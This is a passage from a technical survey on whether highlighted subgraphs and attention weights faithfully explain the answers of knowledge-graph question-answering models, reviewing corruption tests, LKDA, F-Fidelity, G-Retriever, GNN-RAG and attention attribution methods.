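A better option is to swap the target nodes of two edges that have the same relation and node types. For example, (crab, at location, sea) and (bucket, at location, garage) become (crab, at location, garage) and (bucket, at location, sea). Every concept keeps the same number of edges, and every kind of edge occurs as often as before, but the facts are now false. The plain one-hop counter would give the subgraph the same score, so if the joint model's answers change, the model must be using more than those counts.

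It is important to record how many answers change, not just the accuracy. If corrupting the graph makes 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though the graph affected at least 80 answers. Because the model is frozen, all of those changes come from the corruption.

For the replacement test, train the plain edge counter on the same subgraphs, with the same language model and data. Separately trained models differ by chance, so compare averages over several seeds. The results of both tests can then be read together:

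| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Setting the graph output to zero changes few answers | The text decides most answers, and the highlighted facts are not the reason for them |
| Zeros change many answers, but exchanging the ends of edges changes few | The model uses how many edges there are and of what kind, but not the particular facts |
| Exchanging ends changes many answers, and the edge counter is just as accurate | The model uses particular connections, but a much simpler model would do as well |
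| Exchanging ends lowers accuracy, and the edge counter is less accurate | The particular connections help, so it is worth testing the individual facts that the system highlights |

If exchanging the ends of edges changes few answers, a developer could still show users the subgraph, but should label it "related concepts" instead of "why the system chose this answer".

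## Measuring faithfulness and improving it

The previous section's tests changed the graph and left the text alone. You can also cut off the text to see whether the graph alone leads to the same answer. In 2023 researchers did this to QA-GNN, GreaseLM and MHGRN, and most of QA-GNN's and GreaseLM's answers to CommonsenseQA questions changed. They then trained the models to give the same answer with or without the text, which raised agreement to at least 95%, though there are reasons to be suspicious of that result.

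### When the text has already decided

Suppose again that a joint model adds a text score to a graph score, but that the graph score always lies between −1 and 1. For the question about where adults use glue sticks, the text scores are 4.0 for *office* and 1.5 for *classroom*. Even if the graph scores are −1 for *office* and 1 for *classroom*, the totals are 3.0 and 2.5, so no subgraph could change this answer. The user would still see a bold path from *adult* through *worker* to *office*.

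If the text scores were 2.3 and 2.0, the graph could easily determine the answer. The same model can therefore depend on the graph for one question and not for another, and the two pictures will look the same.

You can't calculate limits like these by hand for a real joint model, so you have to change its inputs and see what happens.

### Training with the wrong graphs

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, argued that explanations from models like QA-GNN are bound to be incomplete because the text encoder also contributes to the answer, and a highlighted subgraph can't show that contribution.

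To measure how much the graph encoder contributes, they shuffled the subgraphs so that each question got one that belonged to another question. They trained QA-GNN and MHGRN with the right subgraphs and with the shuffled ones, ten times each. Then they repeated the experiment after removing the text embedding from the final network, and again after also freezing RoBERTa so that it couldn't learn the task. These are the average test accuracies:

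| Model | CommonsenseQA, right graphs | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, right graphs | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.3% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Without the text embedding at the end | 64.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| Also with RoBERTa frozen | 30.5% | 19.5% | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| MHGRN | 69.7% | 69.1% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Without the text embedding at the end | 24.7% | 19.6% | 42.6% | 32.0% |
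| Also with RoBERTa frozen | 24.5% | 19.8% | 41.0% | 36.0% |

For the unmodified models, shuffling made no significant difference on either dataset. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that the text encoder can do all the reasoning, and that developers shouldn't use explanations from the graph encoder.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs a little more evidence. The models in the shuffled columns were trained only with irrelevant graphs, so they could have learned to ignore them. A model trained with the right graphs might still use them, as Raman and colleagues' MHGRN did on CommonsenseQA.

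With both changes, QA-GNN clearly depends on the graph. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA is 30.5% with the right graphs and about chance (20%) with the wrong ones. Explanations from this model should be more faithful, but it gets about seven in ten questions wrong. Aglionby and Teufel accept that the loss of accuracy is substantial and describe how to keep accuracy reasonable as an open question.

MHGRN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA collapsed as soon as it lost the text embedding at the end. They think the most likely reason is that the subgraphs contain little useful information for these questions. But QA-GNN with a frozen RoBERTa did 11 points better with the right subgraphs than with the wrong ones, so the subgraphs contain something. MHGRN may have failed to learn how to use it. (The OpenBookQA results without the text embedding are hard to interpret, because they varied by 7 to 13 points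 between runs.)

They advise that new models use the text only to weight paths, as MHGRN's graph encoder does. QA-GNN passes the text embedding through the graph as a message, so the embedding can carry an answer that the text encoder has already computed.

### Cutting off the text

Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested models without retraining them. They took a trained joint model, cut the language model's output out of the layers that combine text and graph, and left everything else as it was. The result is a text-detached model. They then counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model:

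$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{c}_i^{\,\text{full}} = \hat{c}_i^{\,\text{detached}}\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat{c}_i$ is the option a model chooses for question $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't, regardless of whether either is correct.

On the in-house CommonsenseQA test, agreement was 39.8% for QA-GNN, 40.7% for GreaseLM and 51.0% for MHGRN. (Zhai and colleagues' text gives 75.7% for QA-GNN at one point, but the improvement they report for it only fits 39.8%.)

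These figures look better than they are, since a detached model that guessed at random would agree with the full model on 20% of the questions. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is complete agreement, QA-GNN scores 25, GreaseLM 26 and MHGRN 39. MHGRN's lead fits Aglionby and Teufel's view that it keeps text and graph more separate. GreaseLM scored about the same as QA-GNN here, and its agreement was 17 points higher on OpenBookQA, although they expected its tighter mixing of text and graph to make it less faithful.

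Low agreement shows that the highlighted facts are not the whole reason for the answer, but the graph may still have contributed. The graph encoder may also depend on the text to use the facts correctly. In the round brush question, it needs the word "not", which it can get only from the text, to rank *art supply* above *hair brush*. A QA-GNN that relied heavily on the graph could therefore still change its answer when the text is removed.

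### Training the model to agree with itself

To raise agreement, Zhai and colleagues add a second term to the training objective. They call the method LKDA, short for LM-KG Distribution-aware Alignment:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{agree}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct option a low probability. The second is a penalty for any difference between the probabilities that the full model and the text-detached model give to the options, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The difference is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ holds the full model's probabilities, $Q$ holds the detached model's, and $A$ is their average, then with equal weights

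$$L_{\text{agree}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, A), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, A) = \sum_c P_c \ln \frac{P_c}{A_c}$$

where the last sum runs over the answer options. Suppose there are two options, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the detached model gives 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 for both options and the penalty is about 0.082. If the detached model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is only about 0.006. The penalty disappears when the probabilities are identical.

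These are the results on the two test sets:

| Dataset and model | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN | 39.8% | 98.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, GreaseLM | 40.7% | 98.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | 51.0% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| OpenBookQA, QA-GNN | 45.5% | 98.0% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| OpenBookQA, GreaseLM | 62.7% | 99.6% | 71.6% | 82.4% |
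| OpenBookQA, MHGRN | 73.0% | 97.4% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

Zhai and colleagues take this to mean that the graph encoder has become "a reliable proxy for the model's reasoning process". If so, this would be a big improvement on Aglionby and Teufel's solution, because it reduces accuracy very little.

### Is the detached model really free of text?

After the new training, the full QA-GNN answers 73.4% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and the detached version gives a different answer to only 1.3% of them. The detached version must therefore be right at least 72.1% of the time, which is more than the 68.7% RoBERTa gets with the whole text.

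On OpenBookQA, which isn't based on ConceptNet, the same calculation gives at least 82.0% for GreaseLM without text, compared with 64.8% for RoBERTa alone. When Aglionby and Teufel froze RoBERTa, QA-GNN's graph encoder reached only 30.5% on CommonsenseQA and 40.7% on OpenBookQA, even though it still received some text.

LKDA's second term may provide a much better training signal, because it trains the graph encoder to copy the full model's probabilities for every option, which contain more information than a single correct answer. But training can't extract information that isn't in the input. Without the text, the input consists of a few dozen or a few hundred concepts and the edges between them, which seem unlikely to be a better guide to the answer than the question itself.

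The other possibility is that some text still reaches the detached model. It may enter through QA-GNN's relevance scores, which come from the language model, or through the concepts' starting vectors, which the test leaves in place. Zhai and colleagues describe these vectors in the main text as embeddings of the concepts, but in the appendix they describe the input node features as the question and option passed through RoBERTa. If the appendix is accurate, the detached model still receives the text through these features.

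Aglionby and Teufel's shuffling would settle this. The detached model receives a subgraph from another question, while any text-based features are still computed from the original question. If the model answers from the graph, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA should fall to about 20%. If accuracy stays well above that, the text is still influencing the answer.

(Zhai and colleagues' table of agreement rates also has rows for Aglionby and Teufel's models with a frozen RoBERTa. Those figures look like accuracies, not agreement rates, so they shouldn't be compared with the others.)

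### From matching answers to faithful edges

Even without a leak, 98% agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. LKDA's second term rewards agreement directly, so a high figure mostly shows that the training worked. The term is also symmetrical, so the model can reduce it by making the detached answers more like the full ones or the reverse.

A more basic limit is that agreement measures whether two models give the same answer, not whether the highlighted edges led to it. Agreement is necessary if the subgraph is to be the whole reason for an answer, because the graph must then lead to that answer without the text, but it isn't sufficient. A detached model could work like Wang and colleagues' edge counter and agree with the full model on every question. If it chose *office* because that option has one more edge than *classroom*, a picture highlighting the path through *worker* would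 still give the wrong reason.

Retraining also produces a different model, as it did with LMExplainer, so a company can't use LKDA to explain an answer its old QA-GNN gave. Two models with similar accuracy can give different answers, as the repeated runs of the edge counter showed. This is much less of a problem for a developer who is willing to replace the old model.

### The OpenBookQA gains

LKDA raised QA-GNN's accuracy on OpenBookQA by 9.6 points and GreaseLM's by 10.8, which is 48 and 54 more correct answers on the 500 test questions. QA-GNN's accuracy on this dataset normally varies by two or three points between runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gains.

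An extra training term can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting to the training questions. This should help more on OpenBookQA, which has about half as many questions as CommonsenseQA. But the gains on the CommonsenseQA test were at most 0.1 points, and MHGRN lost 0.8 points on OpenBookQA, so one would have to explain why the term helped the other two models so much and MHGRN not at all.

The new scores, 80.0% and 82.4%, are also close to the 82.8% and 84.8% that QA-GNN and GreaseLM reached earlier with AristoRoBERTa and its extra science facts. Zhai and colleagues state that they used RoBERTa-large, so this may be a coincidence, but extra text would explain a gain of this size more easily than a change to the loss would. Before building on the result, I would want both versions retrained on identical inputs, with the spread between runs reported.

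### Masking the nodes with the most attention

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether attention picks out the right part of the graph. They removed node vectors from the graph encoder's last layer, a few at a time, and plotted accuracy against the share removed. For the LKDA models they did this twice, once starting with the nodes that had the highest attention weights and once in random order. If attention picks out the right nodes, accuracy should fall faster when those with the highest weights are removed first.

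Removing 10% of the nodes hardly changed the original QA-GNN's accuracy but lowered the LKDA version's by around ten points. Accuracy fell faster for the LKDA models even when the nodes were removed at random. Removing high-attention nodes always lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

The difference between the original and LKDA models reflects how much they depend on the graph as a whole. Only the gap between the two LKDA curves is evidence about attention. Suppose accuracy starts at 75% and falls to 65% when random nodes are removed, and to 60% when the nodes with the most attention are removed instead. Only 5 of the 15 points lost in the second case are due to the choice of nodes.

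The plots have only one curve for each original model, so they don't show whether attention was already better than chance before the new training. LKDA may have made the models depend more on the graph without making attention a better guide to it. The scale also differs from that of a picture shown to a user, since 10% of a 200-node subgraph is 20 nodes and a picture might show five.

### Searching for the edges that matter

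You can also leave the model alone and replace the method that picks the edges. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* compares raw attention with two methods that search for important edges:

- GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph that tells you the most about the model's original prediction. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, and the search favours numbers close to either end.
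- GraphMask looks for the smallest set of edges that keeps the model's output within a set distance of the original. Each edge is either in or out.

Both methods test edges by their effect on the output, which attention weights don't measure. The comparison scores each explanation by how much the output changes when you remove the highlighted edges, which shows whether they were necessary, and how much it changes when you keep only those edges, which shows whether they were sufficient. With a good explanation, removing the edges changes the output a lot and keeping only them changes it little.

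It is important to use both. Suppose a model gives "salt water" a probability of 0.80, and the paths through *sea* and *ocean* each support that answer equally well:

| Highlighted part | Probability without it | Probability with only it | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through *sea* | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Both paths | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The second measure shows that the path through *sea* is nearly enough to produce the answer. By the first measure alone, that path looks irrelevant, because the path through *ocean* can replace it when it is removed.

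The experiments used simulated teams of three to five agents that had to reach goals, pass through a gap or find a landmark. GNNExplainer did best on the difference between the two measures, followed by attention and then GraphMask. On a separate measure of how well the highlighted edges alone reproduced the model's output, attention was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine set-ups and slightly worse in four.

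The researchers then trained the models to concentrate their attention, by adding a penalty on its entropy:

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal. It is 1.39 for four neighbours with weights of 0.25 each, and 0.59 for weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. After this training, raw attention did better than GNNExplainer on both comparisons, with little or no loss in the teams' performance.

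Part of their theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker than these results. They show that equal weights make the highlighted graph and the rest of the graph as similar as possible, measured by the sum of $|2\alpha - 1|$ over the edges. But with four neighbours, the sum is 2 both for equal weights and for weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. It rises only when one edge has more than half of the weight, which may rarely happen at a concept with many neighbours.

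The results may not carry over to question answering either. The simulations used teams of at most five nodes and a single attention layer, while QA-GNN uses up to 200 concepts and five layers. In a joint model, if the text determines the answer, the graph encoder can also satisfy the penalty by concentrating its attention on any edge, without losing accuracy. The user would then see one bold line instead of several thin ones, but the explanation would be no more faithful than before.

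### Using explanations in training, or making them part of the answer

SalKG, a training method from 2021, uses explanations as extra training data for joint models. One version estimates whether the graph helps with a question by comparing a model that has the graph with one that doesn't. Another estimates which nodes or paths matter, and trains the joint model's attention to match. An interface could use the first kind of estimate to hide the subgraph when the graph didn't help. The second kind describes the model that produced it, so a developer would have to test whether the newly trained attention is faithful to the new model.

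GNN2R, from 2023, answers factual questions whose answers are entities in the graph. It uses a graph network to find candidate answers, extracts small subgraphs that connect them to the question, and chooses among those subgraphs. The user gets the chosen subgraph along with the answer, and training needs only questions and their answers. The subgraph is more closely tied to the answer than a picture of attention weights is, because choosing the subgraph is part of choosing the answer. But it doesn't show why the graph network picked the candidates.

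### Why deleting edges can mislead

Most of these tests delete something and measure the damage, but some of that damage may occur because the altered input no longer resembles the training data, a problem mentioned in the previous section. In an attention network, deleting an edge also raises the weights of the others. If three messages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

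One solution, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to retrain the model on inputs with the highlighted parts removed, but this can leak the answer. Suppose an explanation method always highlights three edges for correct options and two for wrong ones. After you delete those edges, the retrained model can learn to identify the correct option by counting the missing edges. It will do well, and you will wrongly conclude that the deleted edges didn't matter.

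Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid the leak by making the training deletions random. For a graph, their method would work like this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on subgraphs with a random share of edges missing, up to a limit such as 10%.
2. Delete a random part of the highlighted edges, without going over that limit, and see how much worse the copy does. Repeat this many times and take the average.
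3. Do the same with the edges that aren't highlighted.

Suppose a subgraph has 100 edges, 20 of them highlighted, and you plan to delete half of each group. You delete 10 highlighted edges, which is exactly the limit. Half of the other 80 would be 40, so you delete only 10 of those. The copy was trained on subgraphs with this many edges missing, and those deletions were chosen independently of any explanation.

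To check the method, Zheng and colleagues took explanations that they considered good and added increasing amounts of noise. A good test should rank the noisier explanations lower. In one experiment with images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, a perfect test would have given a correlation of −1 between the noise and the measured damage:

| Test | Correlation (−1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.81 |
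| ROAR | 0.99 |
| Partial random deletion, without fine-tuning | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 |

Ordinary deletion and ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse order, so the worst ones looked best. F-Fidelity was far from perfect, but it tended to rank better explanations higher. On short film reviews, however, ordinary deletion ranked the explanations correctly.

Zheng and colleagues' main experiments use images, time series and text, although partial random deletion was first proposed for graph networks. Their check also assumes that the original explanations were good, since adding noise to a bad explanation may not make it worse. Like an LKDA model, the fine-tuned copy is a different model from the original. It should stay closer to the original than an LKDA model does, because the fine-tuning is brief and doesn't depend on any explanation, but this can and should be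 measured.

F-Fidelity can also help you decide how many edges to highlight. Suppose that 10 of the 100 edges matter and that the explanation method ranks them first. With the same settings as before, this is what happens as you highlight more edges:

| Edges highlighted | Edges deleted | Important edges deleted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.5 |

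The damage rises until you have highlighted all the edges that matter, stays level for a while, and then falls. You can choose how many edges to show by finding the point where the damage stops rising. Zheng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealised case, in which inputs fall into clear tiers of importance and the explanation method ranks them correctly.

### Checks to run before showing a highlighted subgraph

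The checks below start with those most likely to rule out an explanation, so you don't spend time comparing edges in a graph the model doesn't use.

1. **Check that the graph matters.** Compare the joint model with a text-only version over several training runs. Then freeze the joint model and run the corruption tests from the previous section. If few answers change, stop here.
2. **Cut off the text.** Count how often the answer stays the same, and compare the result with guessing. If agreement is low, tell users that the subgraph is at most part of the reason.
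3. **Look for leaks.** Give the text-detached model subgraphs from other questions. If its accuracy stays well above chance, text is still getting in, and you can't rely on the result of check 2.
4. **Prepare a copy for deletion tests.** Fine-tune it on subgraphs with random edges missing, and confirm that it gives nearly the same answers as the original model on complete subgraphs.
5. **Test the highlighted edges.** Delete some of them from the copy's input, then delete the same number of other edges, chosen from nodes with similar numbers of neighbours. The highlighted edges should lower the probability of the chosen answer clearly more.
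6. **Try other ways of choosing edges.** Repeat check 5 with GNNExplainer and with GATT, which multiplies attention weights along each route to the answer. Choose the best method on one set of questions and measure it on another.
7. **Check stability.** Reword some questions without changing their meaning. If the answer stays the same but the highlighted edges change a lot, users shouldn't put much weight on any single edge. (FGAI trains attention to be more stable, but the result is a new model.)
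8. **Check each question.** A method that works on average can still fail on the question a user has just asked. Run the deletion test on that question before displaying the subgraph, and if the highlighted edges make no more difference than random ones, don't show them as the reason.

If you retrain the model at any point, with LKDA or an entropy penalty for example, go back to the first check.

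## Explaining answers when a generative model reads the retrieved graph

A generative model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it doesn't need a list of options. The system retrieves one subgraph for the whole question, not one per option. It can then write the subgraph's facts into the prompt as text, or use a graph encoder to turn them into a vector placed before the prompt. GNN-RAG uses only text, and G-Retriever uses both.

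### GNN-RAG: paths as text

In *GNN-RAG*, Mavromatis and Karypis (2024) use a graph network to find likely answers and a language model to choose among them. For the question "Which language do Jamaican people speak?", the system works like this:

1. It links the question to the Freebase entity *Jamaica* and collects a large subgraph around it.
2. The graph network passes messages for several rounds, then gives every node a probability of being an answer.
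3. The system keeps the most probable nodes, such as *English*, and finds the shortest paths to them from *Jamaica*.
4. It writes each path as a line of text, such as "Jamaica → language_spoken → English", and adds the question.
5. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned for this task, reads the text and writes the answer.

Giving Llama the paths raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong answers, from 49.7 without the graph to 71.3 on WebQSP, and from 33.8 to 59.4 on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. The graph network alone scored 70.9 and 47.8, so Llama added only 0.4 points on the first dataset and 11.6 on the second.

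The graph network weights its messages, but not by individual fact:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \psi\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{v'} \omega(q, r)\, m_{vv'}\Big)$$

The weight $\omega$ depends on the question *q* and the relation *r*. If *Jamaica* has *language_spoken* edges to both *English* and *Jamaican Creole*, the two edges get the same weight. These weights could show which relations guided the search, but not which individual facts did.

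The paths explain the answer better than the weights do, because they are exactly what Llama read. But they may not show how the graph network found the answer. The system looks for the shortest path only after the network has scored the nodes, and the network could have given *English* a high score because of messages along a longer path.

Llama may also not need the whole path. In its training prompts, every path ended at a correct answer, so the model could have learned to copy the last name on each line and ignore the relations. Mavromatis and Karypis say the system improves faithfulness, by which they mean that the model follows the question and uses the right facts. Their two case studies don't test whether a path produced the answer.

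### G-Retriever: a connected subgraph

*G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let people "chat with their graph". It selects a small connected subgraph, gives it to Llama-2-7B, and returns the subgraph to the user with the answer.

To choose the subgraph, a text encoder first turns the question and the text of every node and edge into vectors. The *k* nodes most similar to the question get prizes, from *k* for the best match down to 1, and the best edges get prizes in the same way. Everything else gets zero. The system then looks for the connected subgraph *S* with the highest total after paying a cost *C* for each edge:

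$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{n \in S} \text{prize}(n) + \sum_{e \in S} \text{prize}(e) - C \times (\text{number of edges})$$

This is the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. For WebQSP, He and colleagues give prizes to three nodes and five edges and set *C* to 0.5.

Suppose the question is what kind of water crabs live in, and the top three nodes are *crab* (3), *salt water* (2) and *water bottle* (1). Ignoring edge prizes, these are three candidates:

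| Candidate subgraph | Prizes | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *crab* alone | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| *crab* – *sea* – *salt water* | 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| The same, plus *water bottle* three edges away | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The system selects the second candidate. *Sea* has no prize of its own and is included only because it connects the other two. If each edge cost 1.5, the second candidate's total would fall to 2.0 and the system would return *crab* alone.

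On WebQSP, this step reduces the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18. The system writes those nodes and their edges into the prompt as text. It also runs a graph encoder over them and averages the node vectors. A small network turns the average into one vector, the graph token, which goes before the text. In the default version, Llama's parameters stay fixed, and training adjusts only the encoder and the small network.

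The user sees the whole retrieved subgraph, without any weights. This is a fair picture of what Llama could read, but it doesn't show which of the 18 nodes mattered. By He and colleagues' count, the subgraph contained the right answer for 70.49% of the WebQSP questions. (The system's accuracy on WebQSP is also 70.49%, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

They also asked the system to name the nodes and edges that supported its answers, and checked 100 responses by hand. About 77% of the nodes and 76% of the edges existed in the graph, compared with 31% and 12% for a model that received only a graph token. So giving the model the text greatly reduces invented evidence. But they checked only whether the facts existed, and a model can name a real fact that it didn't use, much as LMExplainer's generator could write a sensible reason for almost any concept.

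### Which attention weights exist

The two designs contain four kinds of attention weight between them:

| Weights | System | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network's weights on relations | GNN-RAG | Which relations guided the search for candidates |
| Graph encoder's weights on edges | G-Retriever | How the encoder made the graph token |
| Language model's weights on the graph token | G-Retriever | How much the token as a whole mattered |
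| Language model's weights on the words of each fact | Both | Which facts in the prompt affected the answer |

Only the last kind is about individual facts as the language model reads them. If the model runs on another company's servers, a developer usually can't see its weights.

Not every graph encoder has attention weights. G-Retriever scored 70.7% on WebQSP with GCN, an encoder without learned attention, and 70.5% with its default encoder. Attention in the encoder therefore wasn't necessary for good answers on that dataset.

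### A graph token that hardly depends on the graph

When He et al. replaced the graph encoder with ten trainable vectors, accuracy on WebQSP fell from 70.5% to 54.6%. When they instead left out the text version of the graph, it fell to 57.0%. They concluded that the encoded and text versions of the graph complement each other.

Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, tested this by changing the graph token in a trained G-Retriever. They used WebQSP, ExplaGraphs (does one argument support or contradict another?) and SceneGraphs (questions about the objects in an image). The last row of the table is a separately trained model:

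| What the language model received | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right graph token and the graph as text | 85.6% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| A token made from another graph, with the right text | 84.5% | 80.3% | 69.8% |
| The average token, with the right text | 85.4% | 81.0% | 68.5% |
| The right token without the text | 66.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| One fixed vector that never depends on a graph, with the right text | 85.6% | 81.4% | 71.3% |

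Running the same model twice on WebQSP can change its score by about one point, so most of the small drops mean little. Removing the text lowers the score much more. Replacing the token with zeros lowered the score by at least 59 points, so the language model relies on the token, but it seems to rely on roughly the same one for every question. The tokens for different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 to 0.998, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

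He and colleagues probably got a different result because their ten replacement vectors didn't go through the small network that produces the graph token. Di Francesco and colleagues' fixed vector did, so theirs is the fairer comparison.

A picture of the encoder's attention weights couldn't explain why different questions got different answers. The weights and the encoder's output would change with the question, but the small network after the encoder removes most of that variation, so the language model gets nearly the same token each time.

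Di Francesco and colleagues found the same collapse in some later systems and developed a training method that makes the tokens vary. They warn that a varying token might still carry information about the question, or a guess at the answer, rather than facts from the graph.

Some systems depend on the graph structure. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disrupting the edges in graphs of research papers lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 89.8% to 54.4% but barely changed the accuracy of two other systems, GraphGPT and TEA-GLM.

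### An encoder with exact shares

An ordinary graph encoder mixes the nodes' vectors in every round, so you can't divide its output among them exactly. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, replace G-Retriever's encoder with one that keeps the nodes separate. In simplified form, the share of node *j* is

$$\phi_j = f(x_j) \sum_i w(i, j)$$

Here $f$ is a small network that takes only the node's own vector $x_j$ as input, and $w(i,j)$ depends on the distances between nodes in the subgraph. The encoder builds its output from the sum of these shares, so the shares are exact.

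The system was tested with Llama 3.1 8B on STaRK-Prime, a set of biomedical questions. When retrieval went one hop from its starting nodes, the system's first answer was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the best ordinary encoder. With multi-hop retrieval, the figures were 29.3% and 34.1%, so exact shares reduced accuracy more than with one-hop retrieval.

For one question, which asked for tablets or capsules that act on the protein MAPK1, three proteins accounted for about 60% of the total importance in a subgraph of 200 nodes. However, when Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 most important nodes in the prompt, accuracy fell from 28.5% to 25.7% with one-hop retrieval and from 29.3% to 21.2% with multi-hop retrieval.

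They call this a mismatch between semantic and structural importance. The nodes with the largest shares were often not directly connected. Drug classes and names of biological pathways had tiny shares but linked these nodes. Cutting the MAPK1 subgraph down to its top ten nodes and their neighbours broke it into separate pieces. A highlighted subgraph that shows only the top nodes would leave out these links.

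That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The shares describe the encoder's output, whereas the nodes were removed from the text. If Ex-GraphRAG's language model gets its facts mostly from the text, as G-Retriever's did, a node with a tiny share could be essential even if it links nothing.

The pruning may also have removed some answers. The answers to the MAPK1 question are drugs, but its top three nodes are proteins. I want to see a comparison between 25 connected nodes and 25 disconnected ones, with the answers present in both. Kor Sade and colleagues audited only this question in detail, and they didn't report how much results vary between training runs.

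### The language model's attention to each fact

When the facts are in the prompt, the closest equivalent to an edge's attention weight is the attention from the answer's tokens to a fact's tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it calculates 1,024 of these weights for every pair of tokens. The simplest approach is to average them.

Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied such an average in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. They gave Llama-2-7B film questions that one fact could answer, along with up to 20 triples that always included the facts linking the question to the right answer. For each response, they measured the attention on those facts minus the attention on everything else.

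If high attention meant that the model was using the right facts well, correct answers should have had more of it. In 5,000 responses, the wrong answers had slightly more on average. The direction also depended on a second measure, which compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with its vectors for the facts. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Match between answer and facts | Less attention on the right facts | More attention on the right facts |
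|---|---|---|
| Close | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Weak | 22.2% | 10.9% |

They also trained detectors to find wrong answers. A detector that used only attention scored 0.55 for Llama-2 and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their full detector scored 0.83 and 0.85, but most of its advantage came from surface features of the answer, such as length and comma count. Without those features, it scored 0.66 and 0.67.

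These results show that average attention on the right facts is nearly useless as a sign that an answer is correct. They don't directly test faithfulness, because a model can use a fact and still give a wrong answer. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) adds that language models' attention across the nodes of a graph doesn't follow the graph's structure well.

Averaging may be the main problem. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head gave high weight to the three field-goal distances in the text, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

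$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer $\ell$ gives to a piece of text *s*, such as one fact, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned weight on that head. AT2 learns these weights by removing random pieces of text from many training examples and measuring how much the probability of the original answer changes.

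Suppose a model had two heads, with trust values of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Fact | Attention, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (crab, at location, sea) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| (crab, is a, animal) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The average ranks the second fact highest, while AT2 ranks the first fact highest. In tests on ordinary text, AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that test many removals for each new answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention in a similar way to find the image regions that affect a model's output. AT2 seems promising for graph facts too, but a developer would have to test it on triples, which are shorter and more repetitive than ordinary sentences.

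### Removing facts and asking again

A more direct method is to remove part of the graph, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Developers can do this without access to the model's weights.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) used this method on multiple-choice medical questions. It finds the shortest path between the question's concepts in a medical graph and turns that path into prose to guide the answer. It then removes one node, relation or triple at a time.

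One question is about a baby born without kidneys. This led to too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which led to underdeveloped lungs. The model had to classify the condition as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path connected the lungs to the fluid through *persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn*:

| Removed from the path | Model's choice |
|---|---|
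| Nothing | Association |
| *Persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn* | Sequence |
| Only the relation between that node and *oligohydramnios* | Sequence |
| The triple that contains that relation | Association |

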